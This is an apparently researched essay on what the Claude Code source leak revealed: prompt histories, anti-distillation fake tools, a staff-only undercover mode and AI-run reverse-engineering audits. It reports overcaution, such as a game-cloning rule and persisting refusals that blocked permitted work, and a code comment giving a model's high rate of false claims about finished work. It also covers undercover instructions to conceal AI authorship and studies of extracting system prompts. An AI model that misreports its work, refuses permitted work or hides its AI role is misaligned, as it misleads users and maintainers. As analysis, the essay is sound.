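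### What readers of the bundle already knew

In *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, Nikita Savchenko argued that there had hardly been a leak. Savchenko examined the ordinary npm bundle, a 13 MB file of 16,824 lines, and extracted 147,992 pieces of text from it in about a second and a half. These included the system prompts, tool descriptions, 837 telemetry event names and 504 environment variables. Savchenko sells a tool for scrambling JavaScript and so benefits if companies worry about readable bundles, but the figures are consistent with the work others had been doing for months.

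In September 2025, Zechner reformatted the Claude Code bundle and removed a check that stopped people from running the client in a debugger (*I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, 2025). Commenters in the Hacker News discussion said that anyone could find the feature flags by asking Claude to search the program, and that people had long been making altered copies with hidden features turned on.

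Users could learn some facts about Claude Code without reading its source. Claude Code shortens long conversations through compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary. Hacker News user d4rkp4ttern wrote that the client keeps the original messages in a log on the user's disk, and had known this before the leak from looking at the logs.

Savchenko's list also contains a Datadog API key. The key was already in the public bundle, so the source map did not expose it, and its presence does not contradict Anthropic's statement that the release exposed no credentials. Programs that report to an outside monitoring service often have to contain such a key.

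The source added the original names of files and functions, the programmers' comments, and code that Anthropic leaves out of the public program.

| Content | In the public bundle | In the source |
|---|---|---|
| prompts, tool descriptions, error messages | yes | yes |
| names of remote flags and telemetry events | yes | yes |
| the program's logic | yes, with meaningless names | yes, with the original names |
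| programmers' comments | no | yes |
| code meant only for Anthropic staff | no | yes |
| features turned off when Anthropic builds the program | no | yes |

### What the comments explained

One commenter under *The Claude Code Source Leak* observed that decompilation can show what code does but not what its author was thinking. For example, when a tool finishes without output, the client inserts a short line such as "(Bash completed with no output)". Someone reading the bundle could find that line but would probably take it for a courtesy to the model.

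The comment beside it, which *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* (2026) reproduces, gives a different reason. Some models, notably one codenamed Capybara, mistook the gap after an empty result for the end of their turn and stopped without answering the user. A comment about a related fault records a test in which 21 of 200 replies broke off early in one group, compared with none of 200 in the other. Reverse engineers could not have recovered those numbers from the bundle.

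AkitaOnRails quotes another comment, about failed compaction. The client used to retry endlessly, and 1,279 sessions had failed at least 50 times in a row, wasting about 250,000 requests a day. It now stops after three failures. An outsider could have found that limit in the bundle, but not how many requests were wasted without it.

Comments in the code can also mislead. One gives version 8 of Capybara a false-claims ("FC") rate of 29 to 30%, compared with 16.7% for version 4. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* concludes that nearly a third of the model's reports of finished work contained false information, and *Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic had tuned the model to jump to conclusions. But the comment does not explain how the team measured the rate or on which tasks. Anthropic may well have chosen hard cases where a false claim was likely, in which case the rate in normal use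 would be lower.

The programmers evidently expected outsiders to read the public bundle. Minification shortens variable names but usually keeps the names of an object's properties. According to a comment in the source, one function returns its two results as an unnamed pair, rather than as an object, to keep revealing names out of the public program.

The complete source, 512,000 lines long, was soon out of date. It did not contain the hidden marks in the date sentence, which first appeared in version 2.1.91 on 2 April, two days after the leak.

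Researchers disagree about whether to use the material. Barbaste and colleagues included Claude Code in their comparison using "a circulated source snapshot". They note that a similar study by Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic has not published the source.

### How code disappears from the public program

Anthropic builds the employee and public versions of Claude Code from the same source. A value called USER_TYPE, which is "ant" for employees, distinguishes them. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* explains that when Anthropic builds the public version, the build tool replaces each test for "ant" with "false" and deletes the code that can then never run. Programmers have to write the test out in full each time, because the tool would not recognise it if they stored the result in a shared variable.

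Build-time feature flags work the same way. Remote flags differ because Anthropic's server sends their values after the build, so the build tool has to keep the code for every possible value. That is why ramoz could read all four versions of the plan instructions.

On Hacker News, treexs thought the big loss for Anthropic was that the flags revealed its plans, while others replied that people could already find the flags in the program. Both were partly right, because the names of remote flags were already public but the features Anthropic had removed during the build were not.

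It also means that the leaked source is weaker evidence than the bundle of what users received. The lowest level of evidence set out earlier is that code is present in the installed file, and a function that appears only in the source may not meet it.

### Fake tools against distillation

The source contains code for adding invented tools to the records of which tools Claude had and how it used them. Anyone who wants to train a model to work like Claude Code needs these records, and a model trained on the spoiled ones may learn to call tools that do not exist.

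The client adds a field named "anti_distillation", with the value "fake_tools", to its request. It first checks whether Anthropic included the feature in the build, whether a remote flag is on, and how the user is running the client. If Anthropic's server has sent no value for the flag, the client treats it as off.

The rest would happen on the server, and accounts of it differ. AkitaOnRails, citing an analysis by the developer Alex Kim, says that the server would add the fake tools to the system prompt. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* says that it would put fake tool calls into Claude's replies. The client's code doesn't show which is right, because it only makes the request. The difference matters to users because a fake call in a reply could make the client try to run a tool that doesn't exist, unless the client was built to ignore the call. The published code doesn't check whether anyone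 is recording the output, although AI Central writes that the system injects fake tools when it detects possible recording.

Ordinary users may have had the fake-tools feature turned on. Savchenko says only the source map revealed it, but the public client that outsiders took apart to investigate the date marks also contained code for fake tools. That code could therefore run on users' machines, depending on the remote flag. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* quotes the code but no recorded request containing the field. Such a request would show that the client had requested fake tools, but not that the server had supplied any.

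The source also describes a way to hide the text that Claude writes between tool calls. The server would send the client a summary with a cryptographic signature, which it would use to restore the original text on the next turn. Anyone recording the traffic would get only the summaries. In a comment beside the code, the developers call it a proof of concept and "Ant-only" while the team measured its effect on speed and capacity. Ordinary users did not get it in this version.

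A new format for tool calls was probably just meant to make the product cheaper to run. The comment quoted in *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* describes a saving of about 4.5% in the model's output and a test to compare the formats, so the paper's description of the new format as another layer of the same defence seems to be a misreading.

### Undercover mode

When Claude Code saves changes to a project, it normally adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. It also adds a footer to pull requests, which are proposals to change a project that someone else may maintain. The source contains an "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees who contribute to public projects.

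The mode is on unless the client can confirm that the employee is working in one of Anthropic's private repositories. To check, the client compares the project's web address with a list in the program. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* counts 17 repositories on the list, while *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* estimates 20 to 30 entries, perhaps because the list includes two forms of address for the same repository. If the address is missing or the check has not finished, the mode stays on. Anthropic could not exempt its whole GitHub account because the account also includes public repositories.

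In undercover mode the client leaves out the co-author line and the footer. It also removes the model's name and the description of Claude Code from the system prompt, so that the model has less to give away. It then adds instructions under the heading "UNDERCOVER MODE". According to the excerpts in AkitaOnRails, commit messages must not include:

- codenames of models, such as Capybara
- version numbers of unreleased models
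- names of internal projects, tools or Slack channels
- the phrase "Claude Code", or any mention that the author is an AI
- co-author lines or any other attribution

The opening lines of the instructions include "Do not blow your cover." An employee can force undercover mode on but not off. According to a comment in the source, this guards against leaks of model codenames when the client can't determine where it is running. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* describes this as sensible, because wrongly leaving the mode on omits an attribution line, while wrongly turning it off could put a secret permanently into a public project's history.

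This is the argument that the mode is meant to prevent leaks, and most of the banned items are consistent with it. Commenters on Hacker News added that other users can already remove the co-author line through a setting, and that many do. One of them, hnbad, compared the line to "Sent from my iPhone" at the bottom of an email, which advertises a product and gives little information about who wrote the message.

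Others read the mode as concealment. The commenter mzajc pointed to the ban on "any mention that you are an AI" and noted that Anthropic wrote the prompt for public repositories. Kim, quoted in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, accepted that Anthropic could reasonably hide codenames but objected to "having the AI actively pretend to be human".

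Maintainers of public projects have practical reasons to want to know whether AI wrote the code they receive. One commenter, rogerrogerr, reviews AI code differently because it contains different kinds of mistakes. Another, mikkupikku, argued that many people object to AI-written code, and that deliberately hiding it from them would be wrong even if all their objections were mistaken. AI Central reports that critics also cited the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. Hiding Claude's part would not by itself make that certification false, since naming the tools used is a separate matter, but it would deprive a maintainer of information that might matter in judging the certification.

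A detail in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* weakens the case that secrecy about AI was necessary. When Claude Code does not recognise a model, the normal co-author line already substitutes the name of a public one, so Anthropic could have kept the line without exposing a codename. But a complete ban on mentioning AI is simpler, and the model might still reveal something in a message it writes freely, so the programmers may have chosen the ban without thinking much about maintainers. They most likely wanted to prevent leaks and were willing to hide Claude's involvement to do so. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

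Ordinary users never ran this code, because Anthropic's build tool deletes it from the public version. Anyone can check this by searching an installed copy for the phrase about blowing one's cover, which minification would not remove. How often employees used the mode is unknown. Commits made with it would be hard to find in public projects because they would look like any others.

### The claim that every user's Claude goes undercover

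Much of the coverage did not mention that only Anthropic's employees have this mode. Hindustan Times wrote that the mode "suggests the AI can contribute to public projects without revealing its identity". *Inside Claude Code* and Scientific American also omit the restriction and describe the mode as something the tool does in public repositories. In the source, the public version credits Claude unless the user turns the credit off, but a reader of these accounts would reasonably conclude that Claude Code hides its part in everybody's public work.

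Crosley also wrongly claims that undercover mode rewrites Claude's output before the user sees it and that it runs in all contexts. According to the published descriptions, the mode gives the model instructions and removes fixed lines of text. It turns off in the listed private repositories.

Crosley is also wrong about a feature that probably did run for ordinary users. The client searches their prompts for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and records that the user seems frustrated. Crosley claims that Claude then becomes "more careful, more explicit, more deferential". Kim told Scientific American that the signal does not change the model's behaviour and only shows Anthropic whether frustration is rising or falling between releases. If Claude does become more careful after a user swears at it, the simpler explanation is that the model is responding to the swearing in the prompt.

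The collection itself may still concern users. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that a company can later use such a signal for purposes users did not expect or agree to.

### Unreleased features

AkitaOnRails counted 44 feature flags for unreleased work, and AI Central estimates that about 20 features were complete. The best known is Kairos, an assistant that keeps running when the user is not typing. It receives a prompt at regular intervals and decides whether to act or stay quiet. It postpones any action that would interrupt the user's work for more than 15 seconds. Kairos has its own tools for sending notifications and watching pull requests.

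A related process called autoDream tidies the assistant's notes. It starts only if at least 24 hours and five sessions have passed since it last ran, and it can read the user's project but not change it. Ultraplan sends a difficult planning task to a remote session, which can work on it for up to 30 minutes before the user approves the result in a browser.

The public version did not include code behind flags that Anthropic had set to false during the build, so Anthropic's server could not have turned these features on in an installed copy. For most users, the unreleased features were therefore only information about Anthropic's plans. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* described this information as the main gain for competitors, since outsiders had already reverse-engineered the existing product.

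The flags were an imperfect guide to those plans. One capability that Axios lists, controlling Claude Code from a phone or another browser, was already available. Buddy, a virtual pet that AkitaOnRails lists among the flagged features, reached users almost at once. Its preview period in the code was 1 to 7 April, and Controlplane Labs' *Buried Treasure in the Registry* reports that the command for hatching a pet worked right after the leak. As AkitaOnRails points out, finished code does not guarantee that the other features will launch.

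## Changes to the instructions sent to the model

Most of the unreleased features in Claude Code's source never ran on a user's machine, but the client sends the system prompt in every session. The prompt and the model's training both affect how much an agent explains, whether it commits changes without asking and which requests it turns down. If the vendor edits the prompt, the agent can behave differently the next day even though the model and the commands are the same.

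But the prompt is not a reliable guide to what the program does. In OpenCode, the description of the editing tool states that an edit will fail if the model has not read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the code. They call prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism". They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which better tools and memory raised an agent's score on a coding benchmark, while changes to the system prompt alone did not. The prompt may therefore affect an agent's behavior and limits more than its ability to solve problems.

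Release notes seldom mention these edits. More than a quarter of the updates that Paixão and colleagues compared changed an instruction or a tool definition, and a reworded sentence gives users no new command to learn. Vendors also have some reason not to publicize text that competitors could copy. One exception is Mistral's changelog, which listed "Loosened the no-git-commit constraint" when the company stopped forbidding its agent, Mistral Vibe, to commit changes.

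### Recording each version's prompt

Zechner, a heavy user of Claude Code, noticed that Claude used its tools differently from one release to the next and wanted to know why. In 2025 he wrote a program that inserts code into the client where it makes network requests, and saves every request and reply to a file. The program needs no proxy because it copies the text before the client encrypts it. The conversation logs Claude Code keeps on disk would not have been enough, since they leave out the system prompt and the tool definitions.

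To build a history, Zechner downloaded the releases from 1.0.0 onwards and ran each one with a one-word message. He could not copy the prompts out of the bundle because the client completes them only as it runs. Outdated versions do not start, so he altered his copies to make them run. For each release, he saved the system prompt, the tool definitions and the text that the client adds to the user's first message. His website shows the differences between any two versions and checks for a new release every 30 minutes.

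The table gives some of the changes he found between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67.

| Change to the text | Zechner's reading of it |
|---|---|
| removed: clean up test files after use | Claude had probably been deleting things it should have kept |
| removed: explain non-trivial shell commands | perhaps a way to reduce the load on Anthropic's servers |
| removed: a listing of the project's files | less clutter in the prompt |
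| added: never run the search program grep through the shell | fixed a fault he kept running into |
| added: no emojis unless the user asks | works better than before, but not always |
| replaced: a long rule on malicious code, with a shorter one allowing only defensive security work | Claude stopped refusing to edit his harmless code |

The second change is relevant to safety, because users often decide whether to approve a command based on Claude's explanation of it. Users who noticed fewer explanations might well have blamed the model rather than its instructions.

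Claude also kept refusing to change a project's licence file from one open-source licence to another. Zechner thought Anthropic enforced this on its server, but it could just as well have come from training. Comparing prompts can't settle the question, because it only explains behaviour that the prompts cause.

The recordings also contained requests that users do not normally see. The client used a smaller model, Haiku, to write status messages and titles, and to judge whether a shell command hid a second one. The command check has its own instructions, so a vendor could change how the agent screens commands without changing the main prompt.

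An old client that fetches flags receives their current values, so a recording made today may mix last year's text with current settings. This problem matters more now than it did in 2025. Zechner's setup also connects directly to Anthropic, so it would have missed the altered date sentence, which the client wrote only for people with a custom endpoint.

### Asking the model for its prompt

Outsiders can record the prompt from the client's traffic when the client assembles it on the user's machine. If the vendor adds the prompt on the server, it does not appear in that traffic, so outsiders often ask the model for it instead. The reply might be an exact copy, a summary or an invention.

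In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 41 commercial models. An AI agent questioned each model up to 20 times, learning which approaches worked. The researchers didn't have the real prompts for most models, so they judged success by how closely a model's answers agreed with each other. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the answers were when the agent repeated one approach and when it switched to another. The researchers counted an extraction as successful if the two scores averaged 0.7 or more.

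All 41 models passed the test, 33 of them after a single request, but only one (2%), Grok, gave the actual text. Another 29% of the extractions were detailed paraphrases, and 68% were weak ones that contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. A model reached through a programming interface may have no vendor prompt at all, and it could still pass by producing such a description from its training, in similar words every time.

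The study's results show that consistent answers can be false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never named the right one under any approach. The researchers attribute this to training on other models' output. They acknowledge that, without a public copy of the prompt, their score measures agreement, not accuracy.

They did better where they had something to compare with. Their version of the instructions for one of Claude Code's sub-agents had a similarity of 0.94 to the text in the decompiled package, and their version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. Across five production assistants the average was about 0.70, ranging from 0.87 for Gemini CLI to 0.62 for Cursor. In tests with known prompts, agreement and accuracy rose together, which is the best argument for using agreement as a stand-in for accuracy.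 But those tests don't show what happens when a model has no hidden prompt.

It is hard to tell how good a similarity score of 0.70 is. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried several extraction methods on simulated versions of six coding agents. Most of the simple methods scored between about 0.46 and 0.69, although they often returned a few paraphrased fragments or a refusal. A score in that range evidently does not require much of the original text. The two studies used different software to measure similarity, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

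Xie and colleagues also lacked a true copy to compare against, since most of the products are proprietary. For the simulations, they used a public collection of leaked prompts as the reference. They argue that this is fair for comparing methods, which is reasonable, but it can't show how close any method came to the vendor's actual text.

For the live products, they pooled every sentence that any method had recovered and scored each method by its share of the pool. A method with a perfect score found everything the others did, but it could still have missed text that none of them recovered. The researchers checked the recovered text by hand and found no invented text inflating the high scores, but without the original prompts they could judge only whether it looked like a system prompt.

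At least for Claude Code, recording one request would have provided the exact prompt for that version and session, because the client sends the prompt from the user's machine.

### The rule against recreating games

In late October 2026, users of Claude Code began to report that it was refusing to work on their games. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, read the complaints on GitHub and found no mention of a change in the changelog or in any announcement. A user called Chasm had posted a screenshot of what was supposedly a new instruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, the instruction allowed original games, games in a genre and games made from the user's own designs and assets, but it also said "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game", even one that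 the user had renamed or called original. The article described the text as plausible but unconfirmed.

Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, responded on X on 30 October. He wrote that Anthropic had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 to discourage Claude from recreating other people's games, since the company's usage policy forbids using Claude to infringe intellectual property. He said original games should keep working and invited people to contact him if Claude refused something that was theirs. menow.fr's *Claude Code refuse les copies de jeux* reports that a spokesperson pointed to this post when the trade publication Game Developer asked Anthropic about the change, so it is fair to treat the post as the company's position.

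Osmani thus confirmed that the instruction existed, how long it was, which model it applied to and why Anthropic had added it, but not its wording. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) pointed this out, whereas Engadget's *Anthropic updates Claude to stop it from recreating existing video games* presented the circulated text as the change he had confirmed. Engadget has "Do not build" where Tom's Hardware has "Don't build", so at least one of them doesn't have the exact text. The text is probably genuine or very close to it, since it consists of two sentences and allows the same three kinds of game that Osmani listed.

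It is less clear how the instruction reached users. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* reports that Anthropic delivered it remotely, under a flag called "tengu_heron_brook", rather than through an update. IBTimes Australia's *Claude Code Game Clone Ban Sparks Backlash* adds that users found the text in a configuration entry. If that is right, Anthropic's server sent the text itself, which would be the first good evidence for Antunovic's claim that the server can supply new instructions as well as choose among texts already in the program. Anthropic has not confirmed this.

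In either case, Zechner's method could easily have missed the change, because a recording made with any model other than Opus 5.5 probably would not have contained the rule.

### Who the rule stopped

The most detailed complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for people who own the physical games. The owner wrote on GitHub that the rule "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work". IBTimes UK reports that the owner first described the projects as licensed but later corrected this, acknowledging that the games' publishers had not authorised them. Buying a board game does not give the buyer the right to reproduce it. One commenter argued that commissioned work would differ from other unofficial ports only if the rights holders had commissioned it. Anthropic may therefore have intended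 the refusals.

This case also shows how an instruction in a prompt differs from a check in the code. According to the owner, Claude kept working after receiving the rule and refused only after being asked whether the rule affected the projects. Constantin reports that the refusals then continued in new sessions on the same code. IBTimes Australia reports that new sessions continued the work, apparently misreading the GitHub post. A commenter suggested that the project's saved notes or Git history now contained the refusal, so Claude read about it in each new session. That would explain the pattern, though the evidence is one person's account.

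Anthropic's support bot told the owner that the policy had no exceptions, but a bot's answer is poor evidence of company policy, and staff later took over both of the owner's support requests. Separate cybersecurity safeguards appear to have caused some other refusals in the same weeks, including refusals of reverse engineering tasks.

Osmani did acknowledge a different kind of mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* quotes him as saying that the rule was also "kicking in when you referenced one just to describe the mechanics you wanted". Anthropic revised the rule in version 2.1.317. Users can now name a game to describe what they want, and Claude should build an original game in that genre. If they ask for a copy, it should offer something similar instead. Since Osmani tied the revision to a release, at least part of the new rule may be in the client and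 not on the server. He described the rule's effect but again did not give the text.

Anthropic had a real problem to address. According to Tom's Hardware, small studios reported that extortionists were threatening to turn their demos into finished games with AI and release them first. Engadget mentions AI-made fan versions of *Halo* and *Grand Theft Auto V* playable in a browser. But the company has published no figures on how often the rule triggers a refusal, and no formal process for people who have permission to recreate a game. A changelog entry would at least have told developers why Claude had stopped. The case for secrecy is weak, since Claude can follow the rule even if users know about it, although some people would have searched the wording for loopholes.

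### How prompts differ between agents

A rule about what the agent must refuse seems unusual in these prompts. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven agents in July 2026, before the game rule was added, and found no instruction in any of them to refuse harmful requests. They concluded that vendors leave refusals to the model's training and their own policies.

This is doubtful for Claude Code. The 2025 prompts that Zechner recorded told it to refuse code "that may be used maliciously", and the text that Zheng and colleagues extracted in January 2026 told it to refuse requests for destructive techniques and attacks that knock services offline. The source copy that Barbaste and colleagues read dates from March. Anthropic could have removed the instruction by then, but it had kept some version of it for months, so Barbaste and colleagues more likely overlooked it or did not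 count it as a refusal on policy grounds.

The prompts differ greatly on most other points. The prompt for Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, is 30 or 40 lines long, while Claude Code's has more than a dozen sections. The table compares their rules on two everyday matters.

| Agent | Committing changes | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | only if the user asks | general guidance, with word limits only in the version for Anthropic's staff |
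| OpenCode | only if the user asks | fewer than four lines in the default prompt |
| Mistral Vibe | explains how, and requires a co-author line | under 150 words for most tasks |
| Codex, newest models | no rule | part of a section on personality |
| OpenHands | explains how, but pushing needs a request | almost nothing in the base prompt |
| Pi | left mostly to the user's own files | "Be concise in your responses" |

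In April 2026, every prompt in the study that mentioned Git forbade the agent to commit on its own initiative. Three months later, the rule was gone from Mistral Vibe and from Codex's newest prompts. A developer who switched agents or updated one could therefore find commits they hadn't asked for.

A single product often has more than one prompt. OpenCode has nine and chooses one based on the model's name. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, sends extra instructions on using tools to GPT, Gemini and several other models but never to Claude, and comments in its code mention the failures that led to this. Mistral Vibe chooses between variants of its prompt through GrowthBook, the platform that also supplies Claude Code's flags.

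OpenAI publishes the source code of its Codex client, but the prompt in that code may no longer be the one the model receives. The client downloads the prompt for each model from OpenAI's server and uses its built-in copy only as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change the instructions without releasing a new client.

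## Audits carried out by AI models, and the limits vendors set on them

Outsiders who want to know how a client behaves often have to read megabytes of minified code, which few people have the patience to do. By July 2026, a language model could do most of that reading. For *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra*, Bustamante (2026) had the model Kimi K3 audit version 2.1.214 of Claude Code three days after Anthropic built it. Kimi K3 also wrote the article.

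Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese labs that Anthropic had accused of distillation. Bustamante, writing on the website of the company bem, chose it after hearing that it was less restrictive than Anthropic's model Fable.

### An hour's work by Kimi K3

The audit took about an hour on one laptop, mostly unattended, and went through five stages.

1. Kimi K3 examined the file with standard utilities for about two minutes. They showed a 236 MB macOS program built with Bun, with the application's code inside as text.
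2. It started Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, in the background.
3. Meanwhile it copied out the embedded application and collected every run of text at least 200 characters long, 24 MB in all.
4. Three copies of the model went through this text in parallel. One looked at permission checks and one at logins, while another listed feature flags, telemetry and hidden commands.
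5. The copy that coordinated the work checked each main claim against the program file before including it.

Although the title names Ghidra, the tool contributed little, and the weaknesses all came from the text. Ghidra spent 47 minutes analyzing 72,108 functions, which belong to Bun's general-purpose runtime and not to Claude Code itself. Its main result was that the runtime reaches the embedded application through a single small function.

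Kimi K3 rated two weaknesses as medium and four as low. One of the medium weaknesses is in a company login server that Anthropic includes in the client. The server gives users a short code to type in, and an attacker with many internet addresses might be able to guess one, although the codes expire after ten minutes. The other is that a mode Anthropic describes as approving file edits automatically also approves some commands that delete or move files.

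The low-rated weaknesses are gaps in a warning about destructive commands, gaps in a filter for invisible characters, an optional login protection that could be compulsory, and a supposedly harmless command that might let someone run other commands. The article describes the last as a hypothesis because nobody tested it. Its summary gives the number of low-rated findings as four but lists only three, and the login protection is mentioned only briefly later on.

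Kimi K3 found more sound features in Claude Code than weaknesses. The sound features include its password storage and its defences against forged login requests. The article concludes that Claude Code is "a hardened codebase".

Bustamante states that the audit verified every finding against the program. Searching the file for a quoted line can catch code that the model invented, but it does not show that the model understood the code or that a weakness works in practice. The same model also made the claims and checked them, so it could easily repeat a misunderstanding. The article itself suggests running the program to settle how serious some findings are.

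One doubtful interpretation concerns the filter for invisible characters. The article criticizes it for stopping with an error on extreme input instead of "failing closed", meaning refusing the input. But a filter that stops with an error has not let the text through. Whether this causes harm depends on the code that called the filter.

The list of sound components is weaker evidence than the list of weaknesses. The collected text is several million tokens (words or parts of words) long, probably too many for a model to process at once, so the three copies must have searched it selectively. Bustamante notes that the copies had instructions to be exhaustive, but this doesn't show that their search was.

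### An audit for one to four dollars

vijaychauhanseo, whose recordings of Claude Code's startup requests date from version 2.1.85, also used a model running on its own. That audit reports its cost, which was 250,000 to 300,000 tokens, or roughly $1 to $4. Bustamante gives only the time taken.

| | Bustamante | vijaychauhanseo |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Claude Code | 2.1.214 | 2.1.85, plus the code of 2.0.29 |
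| Reported effort | about an hour | 250,000 to 300,000 tokens |
| Evidence | embedded text | embedded text, code and recorded traffic |
| Checking | the same model searched the file again | labels for verified and inferred claims |
| Findings | six weaknesses, rated by severity | 24 findings, labelled by confidence |

A string search of the program produced 258,523 lines, and the model had barely one token per line for the whole audit. It can't have read them all, so it must have searched for interesting terms and read the text around them.

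vijaychauhanseo has better evidence than Bustamante about what leaves the machine, because the audit recorded real requests. The explanations are often wrong, though. The audit presents it as a discovery that the client sends CLAUDE.md, a file of the user's standing instructions, with every request, and says that nobody documents this. But Anthropic tells users to write that file so that Claude will follow it, and Claude runs on Anthropic's servers.

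The audit also compares its "hello world" request with one sent in a stripped-down mode. The stripped-down request was about 98,000 bytes smaller, and the audit attributes the whole difference to the user's own files. But the audit also reports that the normal request described 45 tools and the smaller one described three, so tool descriptions must make up part of the difference.

The audit also found that the client reports a hash of the first part of the system prompt as telemetry. It warns that Anthropic could use the hash to notice changes without reading the prompt. But for most users the client already sends Anthropic the entire prompt, so Anthropic would learn something new from the hash only about people who send their prompts to a custom endpoint.

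Labeling claims as verified or inferred does not prevent these mistakes, because a verified quotation can come with a wrong explanation. I would rely on vijaychauhanseo for the size and destination of the requests, and on Bustamante to judge how serious a finding is.

### How quickly the ability grew

In early 2026, HackerNoon published a test in which AI agents looked for backdoors that the testers had planted in open-source server programs. The agents received each compiled program without its source code and usually had to name the function containing the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them. The testers had not hidden the backdoors particularly well and thought a skilled person could have spotted them fairly easily. In April, *CREBench* (2026), a set of 432 challenges built on encryption programs, found that human experts still outperformed the models.

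The best measurement since then is SRE-Bench, described in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). Models can do well on a familiar program by recognising it. In one trial, the researchers changed about 200 lines of a widely used compression program, and the models solved it in ten minutes for two or three dollars. Experts therefore spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs for the benchmark, averaging about 17,000 lines each. They compiled these into 262 files, some protected against analysis, and set six tasks for each. A model solves a file only if it completes all six.

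In the table, any file without a usable result counts as unsolved. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Public version | Without safeguards, one attempt | Without safeguards, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57% | 88.0% | 99.2% |

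*Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026), a legal study by researchers at Cornell Tech, Columbia and New York University, reports that GPT-5.5's and GPT-6 Astra's results were four months apart. The jump from 4% to 57% is the fair comparison. The runs without safeguards also had no limits on time or cost, so safeguards don't account for all of the difference between the columns.

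These scores do not apply directly to audits of coding agents. Claude Code's source is about 30 times longer than the average program in SRE-Bench, but its JavaScript is much easier to read than machine code. A model's training data may also have included earlier analyses of Claude Code, and the model could report details of an old version from that training as if it had found them in the file.

In November, Intezer's agents rebuilt Slack, Apple's Finder and a piece of malware called TinyTurla-NG, Help Net Security reports. The most detailed results are for the malware. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code, which compiled into a program with 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar overall.

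Intezer called this "a statement about shape" and compared the behaviour of each function separately. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the team to add text completion to it, but the rebuilt Finder still had gaps, such as with files stored only online. Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost, so it is hard to say whether an ordinary developer could do the same.

### Why a finding needs a second method

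In the HackerNoon test, most models often reported backdoors in clean programs. Such false positives matter in an audit because most of a client's code is harmless. Suppose that three of Claude Code's roughly 3,000 modules contained undisclosed behaviour, and that a model found all three but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would flag about 33 modules, 30 of them wrongly. Nobody has measured the real false-positive rate for coding agents, but even a very accurate model would produce mostly false alarms if undisclosed behaviour were rare enough.

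EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of people reverse engineering with AI help, found that when a model confidently described a vulnerability that did not exist, even experts often followed the lead. Some spent much longer on those functions than they would have without AI. Vulnerability search was the only AI feature in the study associated with a worse understanding of the program.

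The models make similar mistakes on their own. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave three agents 24 reverse engineering puzzles and read the records of their failures. The agents trusted their observations too much, stuck to plans that were not working, relied on habits from training and ran out of room for information.

Asking the model again is only a partial remedy. In Spence and colleagues' runs without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each file. At least one attempt was correct for 99.2% of files, but for 69 files some attempts succeeded and others failed. The benchmark's automatic grader identified the correct answers. An outsider auditing a real client has no such grader and might not be able to tell which answers are correct.

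A second method helps if it would fail for different reasons. A canary test like cereblab's, for example, does not depend on the model having read the code correctly. It also helps if the model can run the program. Mandel and colleagues describe how Kacper Grabowski used Claude to revive an energy meter whose maker had gone bankrupt. Claude wrote plenty of documentation from reading the meter's software but made no progress. It succeeded once it could send commands to the meter and see whether its guesses were right.

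When a behaviour appears only under certain conditions, as the date marks do, the analyst still has to read the code closely enough to recreate those conditions in a test.

### Obfuscation as a countermeasure

Intezer advises vendors to obfuscate their software, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to read. One strong form, virtualisation, turns the code into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. A reader has to work out how that processor behaves before they can understand the program.

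In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* tested how well obfuscation works against a model. The researchers wrote a small password-checking program and protected it in different ways with Tigress, an academic obfuscation tool. Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover the password without running the program. It solved eight of the 20 scorable versions: the unprotected one, four with one kind of protection and three with two kinds. It solved none with heavier layers. Successful attempts cost $2.39 on average, and failed ones cost $4.83.

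Elastic Security Labs then used AI to develop new protections that targeted the model's weaknesses. The ones that worked filled its context window, used up its budget or led it to take shortcuts, and they were cheap to make. The team tested only defences against reading the code, so an agent that could run the program might have done better.

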